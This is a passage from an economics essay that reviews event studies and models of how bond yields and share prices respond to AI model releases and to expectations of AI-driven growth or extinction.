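The correction to these p-values covers only the choice among twelve bonds. Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values also allows for the choice between windows. For all releases together, that gives 0.078 under the permutation test and 0.16 under the time-shift test. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that yields fell.

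The 2025 version gives a further reason for caution. Across 15 releases, some of them by the Chinese company DeepSeek, Andrews and Farboodi found a significant median fall in the 30-year Treasury yield (p = 0.038). They also measured how far yields moved regardless of direction. If investors learn more than usual about AI from a release, yields should move more than usual around it, but they did not (p = 0.764). Yields moved by ordinary amounts, mostly downwards, whereas Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected unusually large moves in no consistent direction. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find growth expectations rising and called the fall "very, very surprising".

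The 2026 version has no test of absolute changes, but it covers Treasury trading volume, which was not systematically different around releases. The releases could still have carried real news, since prices can move without much trading if everyone interprets the news the same way. Even so, neither finding gives any sign that bond traders regard a release as a major event.

### Encouraging and disappointing releases

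A new model can be better or worse than investors expected, and averaging over all releases mixes the two cases. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They compared the median forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 days after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The 17 are called "encouraging" here, meaning only that AI seemed to be progressing faster.

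Yields fell mainly around the 17 encouraging releases. Changes around the other releases were smaller and far from statistically significant. The evidence is considerably stronger for the encouraging releases than for the whole sample. Their p-value, doubled to allow for two windows, is 0.014 under the permutation test and 0.06 under the time-shift test.

This split uses only the direction of each forecast change. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the rankings. With the short window, the more the forecast moved earlier, the more yields tended to fall. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The corrected p-value was 0.003. With the long window, the correlations dropped to 0.25 or less and the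 p-value rose to 0.441.

Corporate bond yields also fell around encouraging releases, but share prices showed no clear response. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, stayed close to the placebo average around both kinds of release, except for brief departures early in the window.

### The ratio of nominal to inflation-linked prices

A lower yield means that investors value distant payments more. One possible reason is that they have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of a post-scarcity economy. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be the only reason, by comparing an ordinary Treasury with a TIPS due on the same date:

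price ratio = [(1 + ordinary yield) / (1 + TIPS yield)]^(−h)

Suppose two ten-year bonds yield 5% and 3%. Their prices are about 0.614 and 0.744, a ratio of 0.825. If investors lower their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years from 10% to 9%, both prices rise by about 1.1% and the ratio stays the same, as it did for the boom and slump contracts in the first section. A change in the ratio must therefore come from beliefs about worlds in which money still has value, such as how high inflation will be.

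Across all 30 releases, the ratio hardly moved at short maturities but rose at long ones. Andrews and Farboodi say they can strongly reject the idea that only the chance of extinction or post-scarcity had changed. "Strongly" seems too strong, because the rise is only marginally significant at nine years, though it is more significant at longer maturities. The result also comes from the 30-day window, for which the fall in yields itself is not significant after correction. A change in how easily investors could sell TIPS would also move the ratio.

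The direction of the change suggests that investors expected less inflation in the long run. They may also have changed their minds about the risk of extinction, but the ratio contains no information about that.

### What the fall implies in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi built a model to translate the fall into beliefs. It treats the economy as a single household and extends the Ramsey rule from the previous section to *forward rates*, the yearly returns that investors can lock in today for lending between two future dates. Leaving out influences unrelated to AI, the forward rate between year k and year h is roughly

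forward rate = ρ + θg + δ − ½θ²σ²(h − k)

As before, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth and θ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. δ is the yearly probability of either extreme outcome, extinction or post-scarcity, and σ² is the uncertainty about AI's long-run effect on growth. The last term increases with the length of the loan because a small error in a growth rate compounds into a large error in wealth.

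The formula can separate uncertainty from the other causes. AI news that changed g or δ should shift forward rates by the same amount at every horizon, while news that made growth more uncertain should lower rates most for the most distant years. Andrews and Farboodi tested this on TIPS forward rates starting ten years ahead, comparing changes around releases with changes around all dates. Rates fell by 0.098 percentage points at all horizons, a larger fall than in about 99% of the placebo sets. The slope barely changed, so in this model uncertainty explains very little of the fall.

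If the whole fall came from δ, the average release lowered the perceived yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from expected growth, and θ = 2, the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.098/2 = 0.049 percentage points. A mixture of the two could also explain the fall.

The effects become implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, they amount to a drop of 1.47 points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in yearly probability. For the probability to fall that much, investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over thirty years, unless other news raised it in the meantime. Real yields were only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so everything else that affects them, including impatience and ordinary growth, would have had to contribute about −1.3%. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly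 large and some of the model's assumptions implausible. The 2025 version of the paper implied an even larger drop of 0.208 points per release.

Marginal Revolution's post on the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper consisted of the abstract and a one-word answer to the question in the title, "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude nearly the opposite, that investors do take transformative AI seriously. Both answers can be right if the blog's is about whether investors expect a boom and the paper's is about whether AI news changes long-term prices at all. But the paper's conclusion is stronger than a fall of ten basis points can support, because quite modest beliefs about AI could cause a fall of that size. For example, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) attributes the fall to the expectation that slightly faster growth will improve the government's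 finances.

### Weaknesses of the study

With only thirty dates, a few unusual ones could produce the result. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out every possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell around encouraging releases each time, but the fall was no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or trios were left out.

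Of the 30 release dates, 16 are in 2025. In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi had limited their main analysis to 2023 and 2024, which they described as preceding the tariff announcements and other economic policy changes of 2025. Releases were also closest together in 2025. Within ten days in February, xAI released Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The regression can separate the effects of such releases only if each has the same effect and the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold, but think an imperfect adjustment is better than none. They also analysed 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately. Yields fell around encouraging releases in all three periods, although the estimates are imprecise because each period contains only three to nine such releases. Yields around disappointing releases fell in some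 periods and rose in others.

Yields also start falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to leaks, citing METR's early access and the tests that the British and American AI safety institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 before its release. Leaks probably don't explain all of the early fall, because METR got GPT-4.5 only seven days before release, and someone would have had to trade on leaks in large amounts to move the Treasury market. The timing also differs in the paper's 2025 version, where the fall began two to five days before the release.

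Studies with narrower windows give mixed results. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that ten-year Treasury yields fell by 6.6 basis points within three days of the releases in the 2025 version and by 9.0 within fifteen, so most of the fall occurred close to the release. The fall that Christensen and Rudebusch found in the natural rate, also with three-day windows, comes to only about one basis point per release. Their measure excludes the term premium and inflation expectations, which may explain some of the difference.

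Other economic news might explain the fall if it tended to arrive at the same times as new models. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of news coverage, and the fall around encouraging releases remained significant at longer maturities. They also tested whether the fall could be explained by companies timing releases to coincide with other events. For each type of event, they drew placebo dates only from days when it occurred. The events were Federal Reserve meetings, big technology conferences, Treasury auctions and reports on inflation, jobs or retail sales. If releases simply followed one of these calendars, placebo dates drawn from it should show similar falls. At long maturities, the fall around actual releases was unusually large compared with each set of placebo dates. These checks make a coincidence with scheduled news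 less likely, but they can't exclude unscheduled news.

The hardest result to explain is that yields did not rise around disappointing releases. If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the 17 encouraging ones. So both groups may have brought good news, but the disappointing releases brought less. This would explain a smaller fall in yields around disappointing releases, but the evidence for it is weak. The probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all the movement comes from a handful of releases in 2022 and 2023, and the probability did not change around 9 of the 13 disappointing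 releases.

### Open and closed models

All the main models in the sample are *closed-weight*, meaning the company doesn't release the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download and modify an *open-weight* model. Björkegren compiled a list of 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, of which 24 were closed and 23 open. The open ones came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and from Google and OpenAI, which release both kinds. He estimated the effects of the two kinds of release together, using the short window. The table gives the change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after.

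| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year Treasury | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 10-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 | +6.8 | 16.4 |
| Corporate bonds, 15 years or more | −14.6 | +16.2 | 30.8 |

The results do not depend on the choice of the last day. Over the final days of the window, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower around closed releases and 11 to 15 higher around open ones. The difference between the two is the best-supported finding, with a p-value below 0.01. The rise around open releases is only marginally significant by the end of the window, and in some of his checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in yields. His p-values are also slightly too small, because his 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only about 91%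 or 92% of the time.

Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren therefore split the releases by their Arena scores, by their distance from the best model at the time and, among open models, by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these consistently explained the difference between open and closed releases. Neither did the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved, which was central to Andrews and Farboodi's results. Part of the conflict between the two studies may come from mixing open and closed releases, if encouraging news has opposite effects in the two groups. Björkegren's estimates weakly support this but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around encouraging releases, though with less statistical significance.

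It is unclear why a model's licence would matter to bond investors. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, which could increase demand for capital and push rates up. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Or the release dates of the two kinds of model may happen to coincide with different economic news, in which case the pattern has nothing to do with AI. His data cannot separate these explanations. But the two kinds of model use similar technology, so if the releases caused the pattern, investors must be reacting to more than technical progress, perhaps to who will profit from the technology or how fast it will spread.

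When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the average change in yields was close to zero. AI releases may therefore have left investors' overall expectations of growth and extinction roughly unchanged, and the implausibly large cumulative fall in the 2025 version may result from leaving out most open models.

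## Why faster AI growth might lower interest rates

Chow and colleagues' argument requires that the prospect of rapid growth raise real interest rates. Several economists have built models in which that prospect can lower real rates, or in which it lowers government bond yields even though truly safe rates rise. If one of these models is right, low yields are not evidence that investors expect little from AI, and the fall in yields around AI model releases could reflect good news about growth.

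The Ramsey rule from the earlier sections, r = ρ + θg + δ, treats the economy as a single household whose consumption grows at the rate g. But households will gain unequally from AI, and only some of them determine the price of government bonds.

### Gains that bypass bondholders

In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, whose abstract was reprinted on Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate falls to near zero as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The *equity premium*, the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

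In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people whose trading sets the price of safe bonds may own few of those assets, and AI may also make their labour less valuable. If so, they expect to consume less in future even as total consumption rises, so they want to save.

A small example shows how far apart the two groups can be. Suppose that workers consume 70 this year and company owners consume 30. AI raises total consumption to 111 next year but lowers wages, so workers consume 3% less. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the Ramsey rule gives the interest rate at which each group would neither borrow nor lend:

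| Group | Consumption this year | Consumption next year | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 67.9 | −2% |
| Owners | 30 | 43.1 | 37% |
| Everyone together | 100 | 111 | 11% |

If owners stay out of the bond market, workers set the interest rate, and it is −2% even though the economy grows by 11%. But if owners can borrow freely, they will borrow from workers against next year's wealth until both groups' consumption grows by 11%, and the rate will be 11%. The negative rate therefore depends on something stopping owners from borrowing.

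Lenders might not accept future AI profits as collateral, or the profits might be so uncertain that owners don't want to owe a fixed sum. Whatever the obstacle is, it has to be large. Maresca's model requires that owners can't or won't borrow much to buy shares, even though with an equity premium of over 20%, they would expect to gain more than 20 cents a year on every dollar borrowed at the safe rate.

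The same obstacle could undermine Chow and colleagues' reply about inequality. Rich people's reluctance to save dominates the bond market only if they can act on it by borrowing or selling bonds they already own.

In Maresca's model, bond yields of every maturity fall only slightly, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. If the model is right, bond yields would contain hardly any information about AI timelines. The small falls in yields around AI model releases fit this prediction, but they also fit several other explanations. A better test would be to ask bondholders and shareholders separately how they expect AI to affect their own incomes.

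### Winners who save their gains

Faster AI growth can also lower interest rates if the people who gain from it are the ones whose saving determines those rates. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026), workers own no assets and spend their wages, so capital owners alone determine asset prices. As AI systems take over work that people used to do, the income from that work goes to the owners. Owners also value wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. Andrews and Farboodi cite several studies that support this assumption about the rich.

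Let s be the strength of an owner's wish to hold wealth. An owner whose consumption c is constant requires a return of R = ρ − s × c, which is less than impatience alone would require. To keep his wealth W constant as well, he has to consume exactly what it earns, so c = R × W. Together these give

R = ρ / (1 + sW)

With ρ = 4% and s = 1, the interest rate is 2% when wealth is 1 and 1% when wealth is 3. If s is zero, the rate is 4% however rich the owners are.

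This formula compares economies that have stopped growing. During an AI boom, consumption growth adds to the required return, as in the Ramsey rule, and owners also consume less to pay for new data centres and other capital. Both effects raise the interest rate. Caballero therefore predicts higher rates during the boom and lower rates once the economy has accumulated a large stock of AI capital.

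The economy may never get that far, because in the model it can settle with either little or much AI capital, and it stays with little if investors price assets correctly from the start. Only excessive optimism raises share prices and investment enough to move it to the high-capital outcome. If the optimism ends before AI capital passes a threshold, the economy slides back. If it ends after that, share prices fall but the capital remains, workers earn higher wages than before the boom, and interest rates end up lower.

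In an earlier abstract, Caballero emphasised that owners require lower returns as they get richer, and Andrews and Farboodi summarise the paper that way. But rates also rise during the boom, which matters for interpreting yields. Suppose that short-term real rates would be 3% without AI, but a boom raises them to 5% for ten years before they drop to 1%. News of the boom would then raise the ten-year yield from 3% to about 5% but lower the 30-year yield from 3% to about 2.3%.

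Caballero considers the fall in long-term yields around AI model releases consistent with his economic model, because news of faster progress implies more AI capital and lower rates in the long run. But Andrews and Farboodi find that around the encouraging releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, where Caballero's model implies that a boom should raise them.

### Growth that makes government debt safer

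Both models assume that government bonds are safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that they aren't entirely safe, and that AI growth would make them safer. Investors who hold US debt rely on the government to eventually collect more in taxes than it spends on everything except interest. Lustig (2026) argues that since the pandemic, investors have lost confidence that the government will raise taxes to cover unexpected spending, so bondholders bear the risk of such spending.

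Faster growth would reduce the government's deficit because it would raise tax revenue much more than spending. Kung and colleagues use estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces official budget projections. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, mostly on pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion.

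They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, or about 4% of its market value. They say ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, though later in the same post they give 101. With an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, debt in 2055 would be about 124% of GDP instead of 172%.

The growth effect in the Ramsey rule still applies in this calculation, because Kung and colleagues assume that real interest rates rise about one for one with productivity growth in the long run. Without that rise, the extra 0.1 points would add $2.5 trillion, so the growth effect cancels nearly half of that gain. Treasury yields still fall because the compensation for risk shrinks by more than the safe rate rises.

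By their estimate of 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, the average fall of 9 basis points around the 17 model releases implies that each release raised expected growth by about 0.013 points on average, and all 17 together by about 0.2. Those changes in opinion are small enough to be believable.

But 70 basis points is hard to reconcile with how bond investors react to other budget news. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2025) measured how yields moved when official cost estimates came out, and found that a lasting deficit increase of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. An extra 0.1 points of growth would lower debt in 2055 by about 10% of GDP, if we scale down the half-point scenario. That is equivalent to reducing the deficit by about a third of a percent of GDP a year, which should lower the yield by about 2 basis points.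 Yields responded three times as strongly to emergency spending, which is likely to become law, but even that response would imply a fall of only about 7 basis points. The comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the valuation overstates the effect or that investors haven't understood it.

The benefit to the budget is also uncertain. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, lists five other possible offsets: longer lives, support for displaced workers, a shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates and an AI arms race. According to Bove (2026), economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036,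 but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the saving.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors considered the US government a safer borrower after model releases. They found no strong pattern in five-year *credit default swaps*, contracts that insure lenders against missed payments. If only Treasuries had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields might have widened around encouraging releases, but it didn't. However, AI news may make companies' bonds safer too, which would keep the gap from widening even if Treasuries had become safer.

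The swaps are also a weak test because yields can fall without a change in the risk of missed payments. Kung and colleagues attribute the fall of 101 basis points to three such causes: 39 to lower expected inflation, 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to the extra value investors place on assets that are easy to sell. Lower inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell, but a lower term premium could. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around model releases to the term premium. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in concluding that AI is good for bonds.

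### Disasters in which bonds still pay

People may also save more if they fear a disaster that would leave them alive but poor. This lowers interest rates, whereas fear of extinction raises them.

Suppose consumption will grow by 2% next year unless a disaster occurs, and investors put the chance of one at 1%. With ρ = 1%, the one-year safe rate is as follows:

| What investors fear | Rate if θ = 1 | Rate if θ = 3 |
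|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% chance of extinction | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 1% chance that consumption halves and bonds pay in full | 2.0% | −0.2% |
| 1% chance that consumption halves and bonds pay half | 3.0% | 3.8% |

When θ = 1, the fear of a survivable disaster exactly offsets an equal fear of extinction, so the interest rate could look normal even if people feared both. When θ = 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and the fear of a survivable disaster affects the rate about seven times as much as the fear of extinction. As the last row shows, the rate falls less, or not at all, if people expect a disaster to bring default or high inflation, because government bonds then offer less protection.

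Andrews and Farboodi concluded that uncertainty about growth explained very little of the fall in yields, because forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon. But fear of survivable disasters could also have caused this pattern. If a permanent halving of consumption is equally likely every year, that risk lowers forward rates equally at every horizon. With θ = 3, a rise of only 0.014 percentage points in the yearly chance of such a disaster would explain the fall around an average release. Over 30 releases, the rise would total about 0.4 percentage points, a much smaller change in beliefs than those Andrews and Farboodi derived from their model.

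How far fear can lower the interest rate depends on what else savers can buy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) contrasts two standard models. In one, households can only lend to each other, so their wish to insure themselves alone sets the rate. In the other, they own capital that companies use, so the rate must also match what capital earns. AI that makes capital more productive would raise that return and counteract the effect of fear on the rate.

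Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the net effect of growth and risk on the safe rate. They infer from technology companies' spending plans and industry forecasts that investors expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. If θ = 1 and growth were certain, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would add five percentage points to the safe rate. In their model, which includes risk, the safe rate rises by about half a point and the equity premium by about three points. Ordinary movements in the bond market could easily hide such a small increase in the safe rate.

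Fear of losing out to AI could also raise share prices. In Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), investors buy AI shares as insurance against a future in which AI displaces their consumption, and they pay extra because they can't invest in private AI companies. According to its abstract, AI generated the paper. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the same fear might also raise bond prices, in which case yields would fall while AI shares rose.

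### Competing for wealth before automation

Maresca's 2025 paper reached the opposite conclusion from his 2026 paper. In the 2025 model, households compete for wealth because it will determine their share of automated labour. All households start out equally rich and hold the same beliefs, so none are left behind, as some are in the 2026 model.

He took the AI's arrival dates from two sets of forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's and those on Metaculus, and assumed growth of 30% a year after that. A parameter λ sets how much a household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share, and higher values favour the rich further.

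| Forecast and value of λ | 1-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, λ = 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra, λ = 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra, λ = 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus, λ = 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus, λ = 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus, λ = 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without competition, one-year rates hardly respond to the prospect of AI, because it is unlikely to arrive within a year. Competition raises one-year rates most under the Metaculus forecasts, which assign more probability to AI arriving in the next few years.

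In the model, a rush to save raises interest rates because only capital, not bonds, counts in the competition for AI labour. A household that buys a bond gives up a chance at a larger share of that labour, so bonds have to pay more to attract buyers. Meanwhile, the extra saving lowers the return on capital. Households save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca concedes is extreme, and none gains a larger share because they all save equally.

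Whether competition for wealth raises or lowers bond yields depends heavily on treating capital differently from bonds. If bonds counted as much as capital in that competition, they would need no extra return, and their yield would match the return on capital, which falls as households save. So the competition raises bond yields only if investors think that owning companies or machines will give them a claim on AI that owning government debt won't.

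Companies' demand for capital could also raise rates, but Andrews and Farboodi note that good news about future technology can lower that demand now. It can lead companies to delay investments that are hard to reverse and have uncertain payoffs.

### Growth made of new goods

All of these models treat growth as more consumption. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* in January 2025, objects that growth also includes better goods and new ones. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI greatly improves what money can buy, an extra dollar could be worth more to people in the future than it is now, even if they are richer by then. That would lead people to save more today, and interest rates would fall.

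The objection adds a term to the Ramsey rule. If new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by n% a year, the real rate becomes

r = ρ + θg + δ − n

With θ = 1, growth of 30% instead of 2% raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points, so new goods would have to make money 28% more valuable each year to cancel the rise. Better televisions seem unlikely to have that effect, but a treatment that adds decades of healthy life more plausibly could, because people might give up a great deal of present consumption to afford it.

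A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption without reversing it. The commenter thinks most investors who foresee an AI boom will expect the same again. On this view, the objection shows that no one can infer investors' beliefs about AI from interest rates alone, but low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect an AI boom soon.

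The survey data from 89 countries support this reply. The growth that forecasters expected over those 30 years included new goods such as mobile phones and the internet, and higher expected growth still went with higher real rates. But those changes in growth were modest, and AI could bring a different mix of new goods and larger quantities of existing ones.

### Does the growth effect survive?

Chow and colleagues' main defence is that faster growth still raises real rates in models where people can't insure their incomes and in models with overlapping generations. Andrews and Farboodi say more cautiously that similar conclusions hold in "some models allowing incomplete markets". Maresca's 2026 model is a counterexample, because the effect on rates depends on how households share the growth. The defence holds if AI makes everyone's income grow faster and leaves their risks unchanged, since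 everyone then has more reason to borrow, but it fails if AI makes the people who price bonds poorer.

Still, in most of the other models with numbers or explicit formulas, faster growth raises rates to some extent. The safe rate rises by half a point in Wachter and Wachter's model and rises during the boom in Caballero's. In the calculations of Kung and colleagues, it rises roughly one for one with growth, even though Treasury yields fall. Fortune (2026), covering a Yale Budget Lab report, likewise notes that faster productivity growth has historically led to higher rates. The evidence that growth lowers rates is therefore weaker than the evidence that it raises them by less than the simple formula predicts. Investors could expect quite fast growth while yields stayed far below the 16% or 31% that the formula gives for explosive growth.

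The extinction half of the argument is stronger because unequal gains and new goods don't affect it, but fear of survivable disasters can hide the effect of extinction risk on yields.

Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which mechanism lies behind the fall in yields. None of the candidates clearly explains why yields fell around encouraging releases and did not rise around disappointing ones. More precise evidence could separate them:

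| Mechanism | Effect on yields | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to be richer | Up | Bondholders expect their own consumption to grow faster |
| Extinction | Up | Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date lose the same share of their value |
| Gains go to shareholders | Slightly down | The equity premium widens, and bondholders expect to consume less |
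| The rich save their gains | Up during the boom, down later | Near-term forward rates rise while distant ones fall |
| Public debt becomes safer | Down for Treasuries, though truly safe rates may rise | Treasury yields fall relative to those on other safe bonds as budget forecasts improve |
| Uncertainty about growth | Down | Forward rates fall most for the most distant years |
| Survivable disasters | Down if bonds still pay | Insurance against a stock market crash becomes more expensive |
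| Competition for wealth | Up if only capital counts | Saving and bond yields rise together while the return on capital falls |
| Companies' demand for capital | Up, unless companies wait | Investment and yields rise together |
| New goods | Down, or up by less | People save more although they expect to be richer |

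## What share prices can and cannot show about AI expectations

The profits of chipmakers and AI developers depend directly on AI, so the stock market may seem a better guide than the bond market to what investors think about the technology. Share prices do contain evidence about which companies investors expect to gain, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish went too far when they called trying to learn investors' views from the stock market "simply futile" in an appendix to their essay on interest rates. But a high price for AI shares is not evidence of a short timeline.

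A share price combines the size, probability and date of future profits. Suppose investors require a return of 7% a year and don't mind risk. They would pay about 71 today for 100 in five years, for a 50% chance of 200 in five years, or for 197 in fifteen years. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether investors expect the money in five years or in fifteen.

### How faster growth affects share prices

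If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return of r, a share is worth

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend. Faster dividend growth raises the price if nothing else changes. But AI that speeds up the whole economy also raises r, because under the Ramsey rule each extra point of growth adds θ points to the return that investors require. θ is high if people are unwilling to shift consumption from one date to another, since only a much higher return will then persuade them to save for a richer future.

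Suppose that the next dividend is $5, r is 7% and g is 2%, so the share costs $100. Then AI raises the growth of both the economy and the company's dividends by two points, to 4%:

| θ | New required return | r − g | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4% | $125 |
| 1 | 9% | 5% | $100 |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | $71 |

The same good news can raise the price, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on θ. In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues cite an estimate from mortgage borrowing that corresponds to θ = 10, which would lower the price to $22. They rightly say that share prices would fall sharply in that case, but both the paper and the appendix state the general rule backwards. Faster growth lowers share prices when θ is above 1, that is, when the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution* (1/θ) is below 1, not above it.

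Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume an elasticity of exactly 1 in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. In their model, a claim to all future consumption is worth 49.5 times a year's consumption, whether or not investors expect AI booms. If the real economy worked like that, the market's overall valuation would contain no information about expected growth.

### Extinction, private companies and competition

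In the simple model, expecting AI to make people richer and expecting it to cause extinction both raise interest rates, but they can push share prices in opposite directions. In the case where θ = 0.5, faster growth lifts the share price to $125. If investors also come to believe in a 1% yearly risk of extinction (about 26% over thirty years), r rises to 9% and the price falls back to its original $100, even though their expectations about AI have changed drastically. The real interest rate, however, is two points higher than at the start.

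Investors also have to guess which companies will collect the profits, and some of those companies may not exist yet. When Chow and colleagues wrote the appendix, OpenAI was not listed on any stock exchange, so investors could have expected it to build transformative AI within a year without that expectation showing up in any share index. OpenAI had also promised to cap its investors' profits, and a government might nationalise a company with technology that powerful.

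When a listed company owns part of a private one, its share price is only a limited guide to what investors expect of the private company. Before Microsoft announced a large investment in OpenAI, a commenter on the appendix estimated that the deal might add $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's value. OpenAI, according to rumour, might pay Microsoft up to $105 billion, and the commenter multiplied this by ten because Microsoft's shares were worth about ten times its yearly revenue. Another commenter pointed out that the multiple applies to *yearly* revenue, so the gain would be a tenth as large if the payments were spread over ten years. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, which is normal for a single day. Investors may have expected the announcement, or doubted that OpenAI would ever pay so much.

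Competition can also pass the gains to customers. Suppose AI lets every law firm draft a contract for $200 less. If the firms compete hard, they will cut their prices by about $200, and their profits will be about the same as before. AI developers face the same problem if their products are similar, which is one reason AI shares can fall suddenly on news of technical progress.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

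High prices for AI shares may also reflect the fear of losing out to AI, as in Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*. The typical investor in his model is a household that depends partly on wages. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. The jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, in which the household can't invest.

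The household can buy listed AI shares, though. In a singularity, total dividends grow by 50% and the portion from AI shares rises from 15% to 32%, so AI dividends more than triple while other dividends rise by only 20%. The model sets risk aversion, which plays the role of θ here, at 4. At that level, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption, so AI shares pay best when the household most needs the money. The table gives share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

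| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, and one singularity in five causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

AI shares can cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares even when households don't expect a singularity soon. This happens when households put the chance of a singularity at 1% a year, which implies a chance of just under 10% in the next ten years and takes 69 years to reach 50%.

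Nearly all of the difference comes from the household's fear that a singularity would shrink its share of consumption. If it instead kept its share, a singularity would make it 50% richer, and with the same dividends the paper's formula would give about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because AI shares are useless as insurance if everyone dies.

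In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, investors require a higher return on shares, because households gain from AI booms and shares therefore pay most when people are already rich. The three-point rise in the equity premium mentioned in the previous section applies to an economy that consists almost entirely of AI. If the AI sector stays at its projected 2030 size, the rise is at most about 0.6 points. Whether AI shares add to their buyers' risk or insure against it depends on whether those buyers expect to gain from AI in other ways.

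The evidence for the hedging account is thin. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but also says that the Nasdaq contains much besides AI and that part of the difference reflects higher earnings. Data on whether people in jobs that AI threatens buy more AI shares than other people would be stronger evidence. In his preface to the AI-generated paper, Chen warns that one result, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as stated. The valuations do not depend on that result.

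### Comparing companies with one another

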